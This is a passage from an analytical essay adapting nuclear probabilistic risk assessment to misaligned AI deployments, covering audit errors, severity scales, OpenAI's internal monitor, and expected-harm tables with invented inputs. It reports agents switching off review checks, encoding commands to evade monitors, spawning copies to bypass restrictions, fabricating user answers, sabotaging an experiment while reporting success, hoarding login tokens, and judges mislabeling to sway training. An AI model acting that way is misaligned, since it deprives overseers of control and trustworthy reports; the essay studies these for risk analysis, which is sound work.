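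Reactor analysts have not managed to list everything either. Besides the earthquakes missing from Surry's damage states, they largely overlooked accidents involving several reactors. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out the emergency power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Most PRAs at the time covered only a single reactor, so they had no sequence in which several failed together and needed the same staff and equipment at once.

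A missing sequence is less serious than a missing state, however. Even if an analysis omits tsunamis, a code like Surry's can describe a reactor that a tsunami has left without power or cooling. The estimated frequency would be wrong, but much of the later analysis would still apply. Categories that describe a deployment's condition have the same advantage over a list of types of conduct, which has no place for a model that does harm in a way nobody has named. An analyst can still record which systems that model can reach, how many people rely on it and whether anyone checks its work.

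Analysts who use types need a residual category for everything else. It keeps the total frequency right, but its members may have nothing in common, so no single estimate of harm will suit them all. A residual category with only 2 percent of misaligned deployments would account for half the total harm if its average case did 49 times as much harm as the average of the rest. Analysts should therefore give it a wide range of possible harm, and create a new type once several of its cases look alike.

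They can also estimate how much they have yet to see. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the chance that the next case will be of a new type at roughly

> n₁ / N

N is the number of cases so far, and n₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If 500 misaligned deployments included four types seen only once, the chance that the next case would be of a new type would be about 0.8 percent. The formula assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when models change every few months. It also gives every case the same weight regardless of harm, so a rare and terrible type would barely affect the result.

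### Deployments that change type

Even a correct assignment may not last. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on 5,400 examples in a single pass of 40 steps. At step 8, the model had learned most of the task and showed no clear sign of extra misalignment, but by the end it was badly misaligned. A customer who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples could therefore change its type in one training run without the original developer knowing.

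If a deployment is updated monthly and each update has a 2 percent chance of changing its type, the original label would have about a 78 percent chance of still being right after a year (0.98¹²). Analysts would have to attach each label to a particular version of the model and its tools, and check it again after each update. Reactor analysts also revise their studies when a plant changes, but pumps and valves change much less often than software.

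### What an audit's errors do

Auditors will also assign some deployments to the wrong category at the start. Suppose that 1 percent of deployments are sabotage-prone, and auditors flag 70 percent of those but also 5 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 deployments, this gives:

| | Sabotage-prone | Not sabotage-prone | Total | Share that are sabotage-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 495 | 565 | 12.4% |
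| Not flagged | 30 | 9,405 | 9,435 | 0.3% |

Sabotage is about 12 times as likely in a flagged deployment as it was before the audit, but seven out of eight flags are wrong, so the estimate of harm for the flagged group would mostly describe harmless deployments. At the costs in the earlier example, the 30 missed deployments, which don't belong in the group that passed, would cause $30 million of that group's roughly $33 million of harm.

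Analysts can correct the frequency if they know the audit's error rates:

> true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, (5.65 − 5) / (70 − 5) gives the correct figure of 1 percent. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed false alarm rate. If auditors believed that rate was 5.5 percent rather than 5 percent, they would estimate that 0.2 percent of deployments were sabotage-prone, and if they believed it was 4.5 percent, they would estimate 1.8 percent.

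A second audit would help if its errors were independent of the first audit's errors. Auditors who acted only on deployments that failed both would be right about two-thirds of the time, though they would miss 51 of the 100 sabotage-prone deployments. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because two audits that use similar prompts will miss the same problems. Neither would catch a model that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles its flawed training data. Some models also recognize tests and behave differently during them, which can lower the detection rate further.

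To measure the detection rate, auditors could deliberately make some models sabotage-prone and count how many they catch. The emergent misalignment experiments provide ways to create models with known faults. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training. If auditors caught 70 percent of the planted cases but only 40 percent of the real ones, 60 of every 100 sabotage-prone deployments would pass, instead of the 30 they expected.

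## Grading severity

Even with correct labels, an analyst would still need to know how bad each deployment is. "Severe" can describe conduct, such as whether a model lied knowingly or was only careless. It can also describe a dangerous state, such as a flawed program already in use, or the harm people eventually suffer. Most scales for AI misbehavior mix these three meanings, so an analyst can't use their ratings to estimate consequences.

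### Conduct, state and harm

One real coding session shows how much the three can differ. An agent had finished some changes to a software project. The project required someone to approve changes before they were merged into the main branch, the shared copy of the code that everyone builds on. Nobody had asked the agent to merge its work. It announced that it was merging, switched off the approval requirement, merged the changes, and switched the requirement back on. The merge automatically sent the unreviewed code to a running sandbox system.

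The conduct was bad, because the agent deliberately removed a check and did not tell the user. The resulting state was fairly dangerous, since unreviewed code was now in the shared copy. The session record shows no harm. An agent can also cause a serious loss without flagrant misconduct, for example by honestly misreading an instruction and wiping a customer's only database.

Reactor analysts keep condition, severity and blame separate. The code for a fast blackout at Surry, TRRR-RSR, lists conditions such as the state of the power supply, but includes no severity grade and does not record blame. Duflot and colleagues did distinguish a failed pump from a working one that the operators forgot to start, presumably because someone can still start the forgotten pump. On that approach, a code should record conduct only when it changes what can happen next.

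Analysts calculate the harm afterwards, because the same state can lead to different outcomes. The Three Mile Island accident would count as mild if graded by its harm, because the containment held. That grade would be a poor guide to the next meltdown, when the containment might fail. Grading misaligned deployments by the harm they have done so far has the same weakness, especially since most of them have done very little.

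### OpenAI's severity levels

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. An AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, reads the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning and the commands it issued. The model classifies suspicious conduct by type and severity, and human reviewers receive the more serious cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic.

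According to IT Brief UK, the system monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI designed for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means 20 million, about one run in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. If the monitor catches every top-level case, finding none in 20 million runs means the true rate is unlikely to be above about one in 7 million. If it catches half, that limit doubles to about one in 3 million.

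The evidence on how much the monitor catches is weak. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and others that they had missed. But employees report only what they notice, and a model that schemed well would escape both them and the monitor. Some readers of the disclosure worried that a scheming model would not report a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher replied that several monitors, including older models, read every run.

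The cases OpenAI did find include agents that encoded commands to get them past monitors, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI defines its top level by aims beyond finishing the task, and it saw no sign of such aims. This definition is hard to apply when the aim is unclear. In one case, an automated script asked a model for the time hundreds of times. The model began sending back commands meant to trick whoever was on the other end, including one that would have deleted their stored login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt. Some readers thought the model was trying to make the requests stop, but deleting the keys would have done the same damage either way.

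A top level based on scheming could also rank the most damaging cases too low. The agents that broke into Hugging Face four months later were apparently trying to pass a test, so a strict reader of OpenAI's definition might have placed the attack below the top level.

### Two percent of coding sessions

In August 2026, researchers published a search for misconduct in 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from their own work. They looked for two behaviors:

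- Overselling: telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than the record supports.
- Monitor evasion: weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission.

Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric. Whenever Opus 5 called a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol argued that it was not and could overturn the verdict. Of the public sessions, 1.9 percent contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8 percent severe overselling.

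The two-step check removes false alarms but doesn't recover cases the first judge missed, and the judges had to treat a case as not severe whenever the record left doubt. Both choices lower the rates. But almost half of the severe monitor evasion came from a single user, whose projects had detailed review rules for agents to break. Sessions without any checks can't contain monitor evasion. The 1.9 percent therefore describes these sessions better than it describes coding agents in general.

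A case was severe if it was flagrant or consequential. In a flagrant case, the agent acted blatantly, persistently or with evident intent, for instance by inventing test results. A consequential case fell roughly in the top two of the four tiers that software teams use to grade incidents, for instance unreviewed code going live, an irreversible change or a leak of users' data.

One session was severe for the agent's conduct alone. The agent had to interview the user about a plan, but its tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions came back with empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices, wrote them into a file that other agents would treat as settled, and presented a summary of them. The baffled user objected, and the file never left a side branch of the project. A session in which an agent forced through a destructive database change and openly reported it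 would be severe for its consequences alone.

For a consequence estimate, the trouble is the word "or". The severe rate is

> P(severe) = P(flagrant) + P(consequential) − P(both)

so two models can have the same rate for very different reasons. Suppose that each has a severe rate of 1.9 percent and that no case is both flagrant and consequential. In the first model, 1.7 percent of sessions are flagrant and 0.2 percent are consequential. In the second, the two figures are reversed. If a flagrant session costs $100 on average and a consequential one costs $50,000, the average severe session costs about $5,400 for the first model and about $44,700 for the second. These costs are invented, but any large gap between the two kinds of case has the same effect.

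The mixture also makes changes over time hard to interpret. If a developer halved the first model's flagrant cases, the severe rate would fall by 45 percent but the expected cost by less than 1 percent. Grouping pump and valve accidents in a single damage state causes the same problem.

Even the "consequential" half mixes harms, such as a leak of users' data, with states that may or may not lead to harm, such as unreviewed code in the main branch. Judges had to grade that code by where it landed, without guessing at what followed. They could not see the full projects, so they often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered. They also had to disregard cases of honest incompetence, which makes sense in a study of misalignment. Anyone who wanted the total damage from coding agents would have to add those cases back.

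The simplest remedy is for judges to report separate verdicts on conduct and consequences, since they already write out their reasoning on both before combining them. Flagrancy would still help in estimating how often the misconduct will recur and how long it will stay hidden, because an agent that knowingly switches off a review may look for another way around it once engineers block the first. It is little help in estimating the damage from one unreviewed change. It is also an imperfect sign of bad aims, since the severe evasions often came from eagerness to finish, with agents telling themselves that skipping a check was "pragmatic" for such a small change.

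Comparisons between this study and OpenAI's figures also have to allow for different severity scales. A rate of 1.9 percent is about 380 times as high as one in 20,000. Some of that difference may be real, because the agents, users and tasks were different. But OpenAI counted alerts and the researchers counted severe cases, so much of it could come from what each group chose to call serious.

### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

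Scales for larger disasters grade harm more directly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works to establish what people mean by losing control of an AI system. It found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for anyone to estimate the harm. It graded these 12 on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people are affected and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm while it is still spreading, as opposed to repairing it afterward.

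They then proposed three degrees:

| Degree | Description | Boundary | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | From about $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The worst possible harm, permanent, such as human extinction | Drawn at about $550 trillion, for illustration only | 4 |

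The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost $1 billion or more. Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. They could not find a number for the upper boundary, and they warn that neither boundary is exact.

The two axes contain less information than they seem to. Persistence is hard to measure in a story, so they used the estimated cost for both axes. A scenario's severity score is therefore always equal to its persistence score, and the graph is really a single line. The score is

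> score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1.4 billion scores 62, and the cheapest scenario, at $30 billion, scores 71. The $400,000 in computing credits that outside investigators used after the Hugging Face incident would score 38 by itself. The 24-point gap between 38 and 62 represents a 3,500-fold difference in cost, so averaging or adding such scores would be misleading.

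The degrees are too coarse at the bottom for sorting misaligned deployments. Stix and colleagues treat today's incidents as deviations, including one in which an AI agent deleted a company's production database and another in which an agent bought something without asking its user. A useless reference in a student's paper would also be a deviation, as would a failure that cost $1 billion. They consider this reasonable because calling every such mistake a loss of control would make the term useless. But an analyst who wants to know how much harm current deployments do would find nearly all of them in one category.

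The degrees also describe final outcomes, so nobody can assign one when a deployment begins. The Playbook's closest counterpart to a plant damage state is its separate "state of vulnerability". Society is in that state once advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Like Surry's codes, the definition covers what could happen next and leaves out the cause.

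### Six levels of harm

In Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, the scale has more steps and is part of a full method. Assessors write scenarios of how a model could cause harm and give each one a harm severity level and a likelihood level. Each severity level has thresholds for several kinds of loss, including these:

| Level | Deaths | Damage in dollars | Example |
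|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | 200 million | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | 7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | 40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | 35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | 400 trillion | A third world war |

Wisakanto and colleagues set the thresholds for deaths by multiplying consecutive Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. They rounded the products, which start at 21 and continue with 21 × 34 = 714, 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Each level is therefore wider than the last. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is about 34 times the one below it, and the boundary between levels 5 and 6 is about 144 times the one below it. The researchers chose this pattern because AI harms can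 cascade through society from local incidents to global ones.

Two of the published thresholds look like misprints. At levels up to 3 and at level 5, the scale equates one death with $10 million of damage, so the dollar threshold for level 4 should be $400 billion, ten times the printed figure. The scale also equates one death with roughly 300 people out of work for a year or more. Level 4 requires 12 million people out of work, but level 5 requires only 15,000, where the pattern would give about a billion. An assessor who followed the printed table could therefore assign level 5 to a fairly ordinary round of layoffs.

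These levels grade only harm, so they avoid the mixture in the study of coding sessions, but their boundaries don't match the Playbook's. A loss of $1.4 billion, equivalent to 140 deaths at $10 million per death, falls inside level 2. An event causing slightly less harm than that would be a "deviation" on one scale and "tragic" on the other.

Likelihood levels mostly go up by factors of ten. A table combines the severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The combination loses a good deal of information, as the cells with a risk level of 7 show:

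| Harm severity level | Lowest likelihood in the cell | Lowest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | 400 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,500 |
| 6 | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 |

The expected deaths in the last column, calculated by multiplying the lowest severity by the lowest likelihood, differ by a factor of about 70. Wisakanto and colleagues reasonably consider coarse bands more honest than exact probabilities when there are no past cases to count. An analyst who needs an expected total should keep the severity and likelihood bands and discard the risk level.

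The method's report card also shows the highest risk level among the scenarios for each part of the model, so that minor scenarios can't dilute a major one. The highest level would be 6 whether a model had one scenario at level 6 or fifty, whereas the nuclear risk equation adds the scenarios up.

### What makes the same fault worse

A severity scale helps an analyst only if the analyst can predict where a deployment will fall on it. Two deployments with the same fault can fall several levels apart because of conditions the analyst could record in advance.

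Stix and colleagues recommend focusing on three such conditions. The deployment context is what people use the system for and where. Affordances are the means it has to affect the world, such as a connection to a bank's servers. Permissions are what it may do with those means. They chose these conditions because researchers don't agree on which capabilities or tendencies would lead to a loss of control, or at what level, whereas a company can limit permissions today.

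Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, puts a similar idea into a formula borrowed from banking regulation. The "blast radius" of a misaligned model m is

> ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

ECAR stands for effective compute-at-risk. C is the computing power used to train the model, a rough measure of its capability. A is the model's autonomy, and R is the share of other systems and users the model can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

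Suppose a new research model has C = 100 and A = 0.9 but works in a sealed environment, so R is 0.001. It scores 0.09, while an older customer service model with C = 10, A = 0.2 and R = 0.8 scores 1.6, about 18 times as much. Mehta recognizes that this could make a powerful model look harmless just because it is isolated, and adds a minimum R for capable models. With a minimum of 0.05, the research model would score 4.5 and the order would reverse. The ranking therefore depends on which minimum is chosen. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposedly isolated, so the minimum should not be tiny.

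ECAR has no term for how quickly people notice a problem or whether they can undo the damage. For a fault that goes on doing harm until someone stops it, a rough formula that includes both is

> H = U × v × T × (1 − ρ)

U is the number of people affected per day, v is the loss to each, T is the number of days until someone stops the fault, and ρ is the share of the loss that can be reversed. Suppose an agent's bad code overcharges 200 customers a day by $60 each. After ten days the gross loss is $120,000, and if refunds recover 95 percent, the net loss is $6,000. If nobody notices for 100 days, the net loss is $60,000. If the fault instead leaked medical records, at a loss of $60 to each patient, none of the loss could be reversed, and the net loss after ten days would be the full $120,000.

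T hardly matters for a single act, such as deleting the only backup of a database, because the damage is complete at once. Capability has no separate term, but a more capable model raises the other inputs because it can reach more people than its permissions suggest and hide a problem for longer.

### Four cases in a grid

The table compares one case of each candidate type on five attributes. The payment and experiment cases come from simulations, and the other two actually happened.

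| Attribute | Reward hacking: an agent deletes the test that protects payment software | Sycophancy: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Sabotage: Gemini 3.1 Pro voids a safety experiment and reports success | Power-seeking: Claude Opus 4.6 collects spare login tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Ordinary coding | Ordinary conversation | Altering an experiment without leaving obvious signs | Finding and using tokens |
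| Permissions | Changing code that goes into use | Talking to users | Running the experiment and reporting on it | Internal systems, plus whatever the tokens open |
| People exposed | Every cardholder | Hundreds of millions | One team, then everyone who uses the released model | One company and its customers |
| Time to detection | Unknown, since no other test finds the defect | Three days until OpenAI began withdrawing it | Until the project leader asked, just before release | Found during an internal pilot |
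| Reversibility | Refunds can cover most of it | The update, yes; its effects on users, only partly | Easy before release, hard afterwards | Easy until the model uses the tokens |

The sabotage case is the worst of the four in conduct, because the model deceived the people it worked for. The flattering chatbot is far worse in the number of people exposed, although nothing it did needed unusual skill or permission. The token collector had done no known damage, but it was the only one that was dangerous because of access it could use later.

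Small changes to the cases in the table can change their order of severity. If the payment company ran a second, independent test every night, the deleted test would cost it one day of refunds. An agent that deleted a test from a program its user was about to throw away would do no harm, though the case would belong in the same column.

Like the agent that switched off the approval requirement, another agent in the coding sessions weakened oversight of its own code, in this case by skipping a project's automatic checks when saving its work. The researchers called the first case severe and the second not severe, partly because of how deliberate each agent was and partly because of where the code went. The second agent's changes went to a side branch, where a person still had to approve them.

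### When the setting matters more than the type

These comparisons suggest an objection to the whole scheme. If severity depends mainly on permissions, users and detection, then sorting deployments by type of misbehavior tells an analyst little about consequences. The table shows an invented case that makes the objection as strong as possible, with expected harm per deployment-year:

| | Few permissions, quick detection | Wide permissions, slow detection |
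|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Sabotage | $5,000 | $5 million |

Knowing the setting narrows the estimate by a factor of a thousand, compared with a factor of five for knowing the type. An average for reward hacking alone would also go out of date as companies gave their agents more freedom. The average would be about $11,000 if 1 percent of reward-hacking deployments had wide permissions and about $101,000 if 10 percent did, even though the models would be no more inclined to cheat. Permissions seem likely to widen, and Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to push companies that way.

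A category can include a deployment's attributes as well as its type. Reactor analysts did this when they defined damage states separately for each plant. One category could be "reward hacking, wide permissions, slow detection", with its own estimate of harm. Four types and five attributes with three values each would give 972 combinations, far fewer than Surry's analysts started with. Analysts of AI could likewise drop the rarest combinations, except those that include sabotage, and merge those that lead to similar harm.

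The type belongs in the code when two deployments with identical attributes would still have different consequences. Cutting the number of users by nine-tenths should cut the harm from a sycophantic chatbot by about nine-tenths, but it might do almost nothing to reduce the harm from a model with access to a company's training data. Analysts can use the type to decide which attributes to multiply and which to watch. Where two types give the same estimate in the same setting, as the two test-deleting models do for the first double charges, analysts can merge them.

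Including attributes such as permissions and detection time in the category works less well when the model can change them. A reactor does not change its own power supply to suit itself, but a power-seeking model widens its own permissions, and a saboteur can delay detection by hiding the evidence. Stix and colleagues also warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. For these two types, the permissions and detection times recorded in the code would be much less certain than a count of users.

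## From categories to consequence estimates

To estimate harm from damage categories, an analyst needs to know how many deployments fall into each category in a year and how likely each one is to cause a given kind of harm. Multiplying the two numbers for each category and adding the results gives the expected harm, as in the reactor equation. Nobody has reliable values for either number, so every input in the following example is invented. The example can still help show which inputs matter most and what analysts lose by merging categories.

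### A year with 100 deployments

Suppose that companies run 100 large deployments of AI models in a year. Thirty of them reward-hack, 20 are sycophantic and one is sabotage-prone. Power-seeking deployments occur once every five years on average, or 0.2 a year. To keep the example simple, no deployment has two faults.

The analyst estimates two kinds of harm. National-scale harm means a single event that costs at least $1.4 billion, the lower boundary Stix and colleagues use for a bounded loss of control. Permanent loss of control means people can never regain control of an AI system or undo the damage.

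| Category | Deployments per year | Chance of national-scale harm from each | Expected national-scale harms per year | Chance of permanent loss of control from each | Expected permanent losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003 | 1 in 1 million | 0.00003 |
| Sycophancy | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 10 million | 0.000002 |
| Sabotage | 1 | 1 in 200 | 0.005 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
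| Power-seeking | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 0.002 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0002 |
| Total | 51.2 | | 0.012 | | 0.00033 |

The totals come to about one national-scale harm every 83 years and one permanent loss of control every 3,000 years. Adding the two rates would count some events twice, because a permanent loss of control would also count as a national-scale harm.

Reward hacking is the most common fault, found in 59 percent of the misaligned deployments. Sabotage causes the most national-scale harm, 42 percent of the total, although only one deployment in 100 is prone to it. Power-seeking accounts for 60 percent of the permanent losses but only 0.4 percent of the misaligned deployments. Sycophancy accounts for 39 percent of the misaligned deployments and 0.6 percent of the permanent losses.

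The best use of a safety budget therefore depends on which harm matters most. Halving the number of reward-hacking deployments would cut national-scale harm by about 13 percent but permanent losses by less than 5 percent. Halving power-seeking deployments would cut national-scale harm by 8 percent but permanent losses by 30 percent.

### Splitting up the reward hackers

The 30 reward-hacking deployments could differ in what the models have permission to do. Suppose that 29 of them have few permissions and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing national-scale harm, while the other has many permissions and a 270 in 100,000 chance.

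| | Few permissions | Many permissions | Expected national-scale harms per year from reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 29 | 1 | 0.0030 |
| After companies grant more permissions | 20 | 10 | 0.0272 |

Splitting the category makes almost no difference to this year's estimate. But if companies later give many permissions to ten of the 30 models, the expected harm from reward hacking rises about ninefold. The total for all four categories triples, from 0.012 to 0.036, and reward hacking then accounts for three-quarters of it. An analyst with one undivided category would still count 30 reward hackers, multiply by 1 in 10,000 and report no change.

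The split also suggests cutting the permissions of the one deployment that has many, which causes 90 percent of this year's harm from reward hacking. This would reduce national-scale harm by 22 percent, slightly more than halving the number of sabotage-prone deployments would. Engineers also know how to restrict a model's permissions, but nobody has a dependable way to make a model less prone to sabotage.

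Splitting a category adds work, because each new category needs its own count and its own probabilities. It is worth doing when the subgroups differ greatly in risk and their shares of the category could change.

### What a factor of 100 does to the answer

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that people tend to trust numbers too much when they look precise. A total of 0.012 looks precise even though each probability behind it could easily be ten times too high or too low.

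One way to represent this is a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value. Let each chance of harm in the first table be a median, with a 90 percent probability that the true value lies within a factor of ten on either side. Then

> mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.4

The mean is about 2.7 times the median, so using the mean raises the expected number of national-scale harms from 0.012 to 0.032 a year. The increase comes from uncertainty alone, because values far above the median add more to the average than values far below it take away. Event V's mean frequency at Surry was far above its median for the same reason.

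The range for the total depends on whether the errors are related. If all four estimates are ten times too high or ten times too low together, perhaps because they came from the same experts, the sum of the medians could range from 0.0012 to 0.12. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the range is narrower.

Uncertainty in the counts widens the range further. If a category's count and its chance of harm each have a 90 percent range spanning a factor of 100, and the errors are independent, the range for their product spans a factor of about 670 (100 to the power of √2). If the errors always go in the same direction, it spans a factor of 10,000. That could happen with a model that hides its conduct well, since auditors would undercount such models and underestimate the harm they do.

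If errors in the estimated chances of harm are independent, there is only about a 60 percent probability that sabotage causes more national-scale harm than reward hacking, so their order in the table means little. But there is a 99 percent probability that power-seeking causes more permanent losses than sycophancy, because their medians differ by a factor of 100.

Estimates of how much harm would change can also be less sensitive to errors than estimates of total harm. Suppose the 0.27 percent chance for reward hackers with many permissions is ten times too high. Giving many permissions to ten models instead of one would then multiply the harm from reward hacking by about five. If the chance is ten times too low, the multiplier is about ten. This year's harm from reward hacking differs by a factor of nearly 50 between the two cases, but the wider permissions are a serious problem in both.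 Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models in general. Two models may give different estimates of the annual damage but the same answer about which precautions would reduce it most, and that may be enough for a decision.

### Where real inputs could come from

The most direct source is a record of what has happened. Even a record without disasters is informative. If n independent deployments pass without a certain harm, the chance of that harm per deployment is unlikely to be above about 3/n. With 30 reward-hacking deployments a year, an analyst would need 1,000 years without the harm to support the table's figure of 1 in 10,000.

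The real world has far more than 100 deployments. At the rates in the table, a million deployments would cause about 120 national-scale harms a year, but no misaligned model is known to have caused one. If the million included 300,000 reward hackers, a year without such a harm would suggest that each reward hacker's annual chance of causing one is below about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the invented value. But deployments of the same model share its flaws, so they are not independent trials. A year without such a harm is also weak evidence about later years in which models are more capable and have more permissions.

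According to Jackson and colleagues, incident records often show that something went wrong without describing which tools or abilities an AI system used, and investigators may not be able to separate the system's role from that of the people involved. Developers may also publicize their successes more than their failures.

Even a well-documented harm can be hard to measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion. Much of the gap exists because the larger figure is global and includes spending on defense. An analyst who picked the wrong dataset could still be off by a factor of 30 before making any assumption about AI.

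Tests are a second source, and they are better for estimating how many deployments fall into each category than for estimating the consequences. An audit can estimate how many deployments reward-hack, subject to auditors' errors, but no one can cause a national disaster to measure its damage. Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) most useful for finding out whether a model has an ability at all, and much less useful for estimating how often anyone would use that ability in practice or what would result.

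Errors in tests can also affect many inputs at once. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) expect that the chance of such a failure would outweigh any other input if analysts included it.

### Asking experts

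For most of the conditional probabilities, analysts would have to rely on expert judgment, as the NUREG-1150 team did for the physics of melting fuel. Murray and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organization SaferAI, use a procedure called IDEA, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate:

1. Each expert makes private estimates.
2. The group discusses them, and experienced forecasters question the reasoning.
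3. Each expert revises the estimates in private.
4. The analysts combine the revised estimates.

For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Asking for the extremes helps reduce overconfidence. In the example, a question might be "Given a sabotage-prone deployment with these permissions and this level of monitoring, what is the chance that it causes a national-scale harm within a year?"

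How analysts combine the experts' answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. Suppose three experts answer 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is 0.37 percent, and the most pessimistic answer accounts for 90 percent of it. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is 0.1 percent. Neither method is obviously right. Murray and colleagues run thousands of simulated trials, each using inputs from a single randomly chosen expert. This keeps each expert's beliefs consistent within a trial, and it gives extreme views the same weight as the ordinary average does.

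The procedure can take experts up to a month of part-time work for one risk model, and few people know both AI and the relevant field well. There is also little evidence of how accurate the answers are. In a small check, Murray and colleagues changed three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and he objected to all three. This shows that one expert could spot planted errors in a field with many past cases. But there have been no catastrophic losses of control to learn from, and Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to give informed judgments without data.

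To save time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts and averaged its answers. In an earlier test, its estimates followed the same trend as those of one of two groups of human experts. In another comparison, it rated AI as substantially less useful to attackers than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues think this is because the model put less weight on a narrow benchmark, and they may well be right.

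The shortcut is riskier for misalignment. Jackson and colleagues worry that AI systems used to estimate the risk from similar systems might recognize the purpose of the exercise. The judges that Lynch and colleagues tested gave more false labels when truthful ones would have changed how developers trained later models. A model asked how much damage a power-seeking model could do might have a similar reason to give a low estimate.

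### SaferAI's scenarios

Damage categories start from a kind of deployment, while SaferAI's method starts from a specific story. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and method. Their lists give 560 combinations, which they narrow down to a small set by looking at past attacks and removing unrealistic pairings, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defense network. The expected annual damage in each story is

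> number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Some researchers first estimate the damage without AI, then ask experts how much each factor in that estimate would change if attackers had a model with a given level of ability. The difference between the two damage estimates is the harm that AI adds.

Experts can judge a concrete step, such as whether an attacker could get into a company's network, more easily than the chance that a sabotage-prone deployment causes a disaster. Breaking the problem into steps also shows which step holds attackers back. But Murray and colleagues found that too much detail can make the estimates worse. When they divide a step into specific routes, they leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a rough overall guess. Their choice of scenarios also favors attacks that have happened before.

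The method would need changes for misaligned deployments, because the model itself does the damage and there is no AI-free baseline to subtract. Murray and colleagues believe it can cover loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues used a similar calculation and could not get a defensible figure for biological weapons from the available evidence. They did produce figures for cyberattacks, but most of the inputs were their own illustrative values.

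Experts could still use scenarios to estimate the probabilities inside a damage category. Suppose a sabotage-prone model has a 10 percent chance of damaging something important in a year, and the damage has a 50 percent chance of going unnoticed until people rely on the damaged work. If that reliance leads to national-scale harm 10 percent of the time, the overall chance is 0.5 percent, the 1 in 200 shown in the table. Experts could discuss and revise each of the three figures separately. They would also need to add other routes to the same harm, and the total would be too low if they missed any.

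### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each factor to the factors it directly influences, and a table of probabilities for each factor. Murray and colleagues use one to combine the steps of their scenarios, so a Bayesian network can be part of the scenario method as well as an alternative to it.

The diagram makes visible the central assumption of damage categories, which is that once a deployment's category is known, its history doesn't help predict the harm. Suppose an analyst draws an arrow from "flawed training" to "reward hacking" and another from "reward hacking" to "national-scale harm", but none directly from "flawed training" to the harm. The analyst is then assuming that flawed training affects the harm only through reward hacking. A colleague who doubts this can add the missing arrow, estimate its effect and see whether the estimated harm changes.

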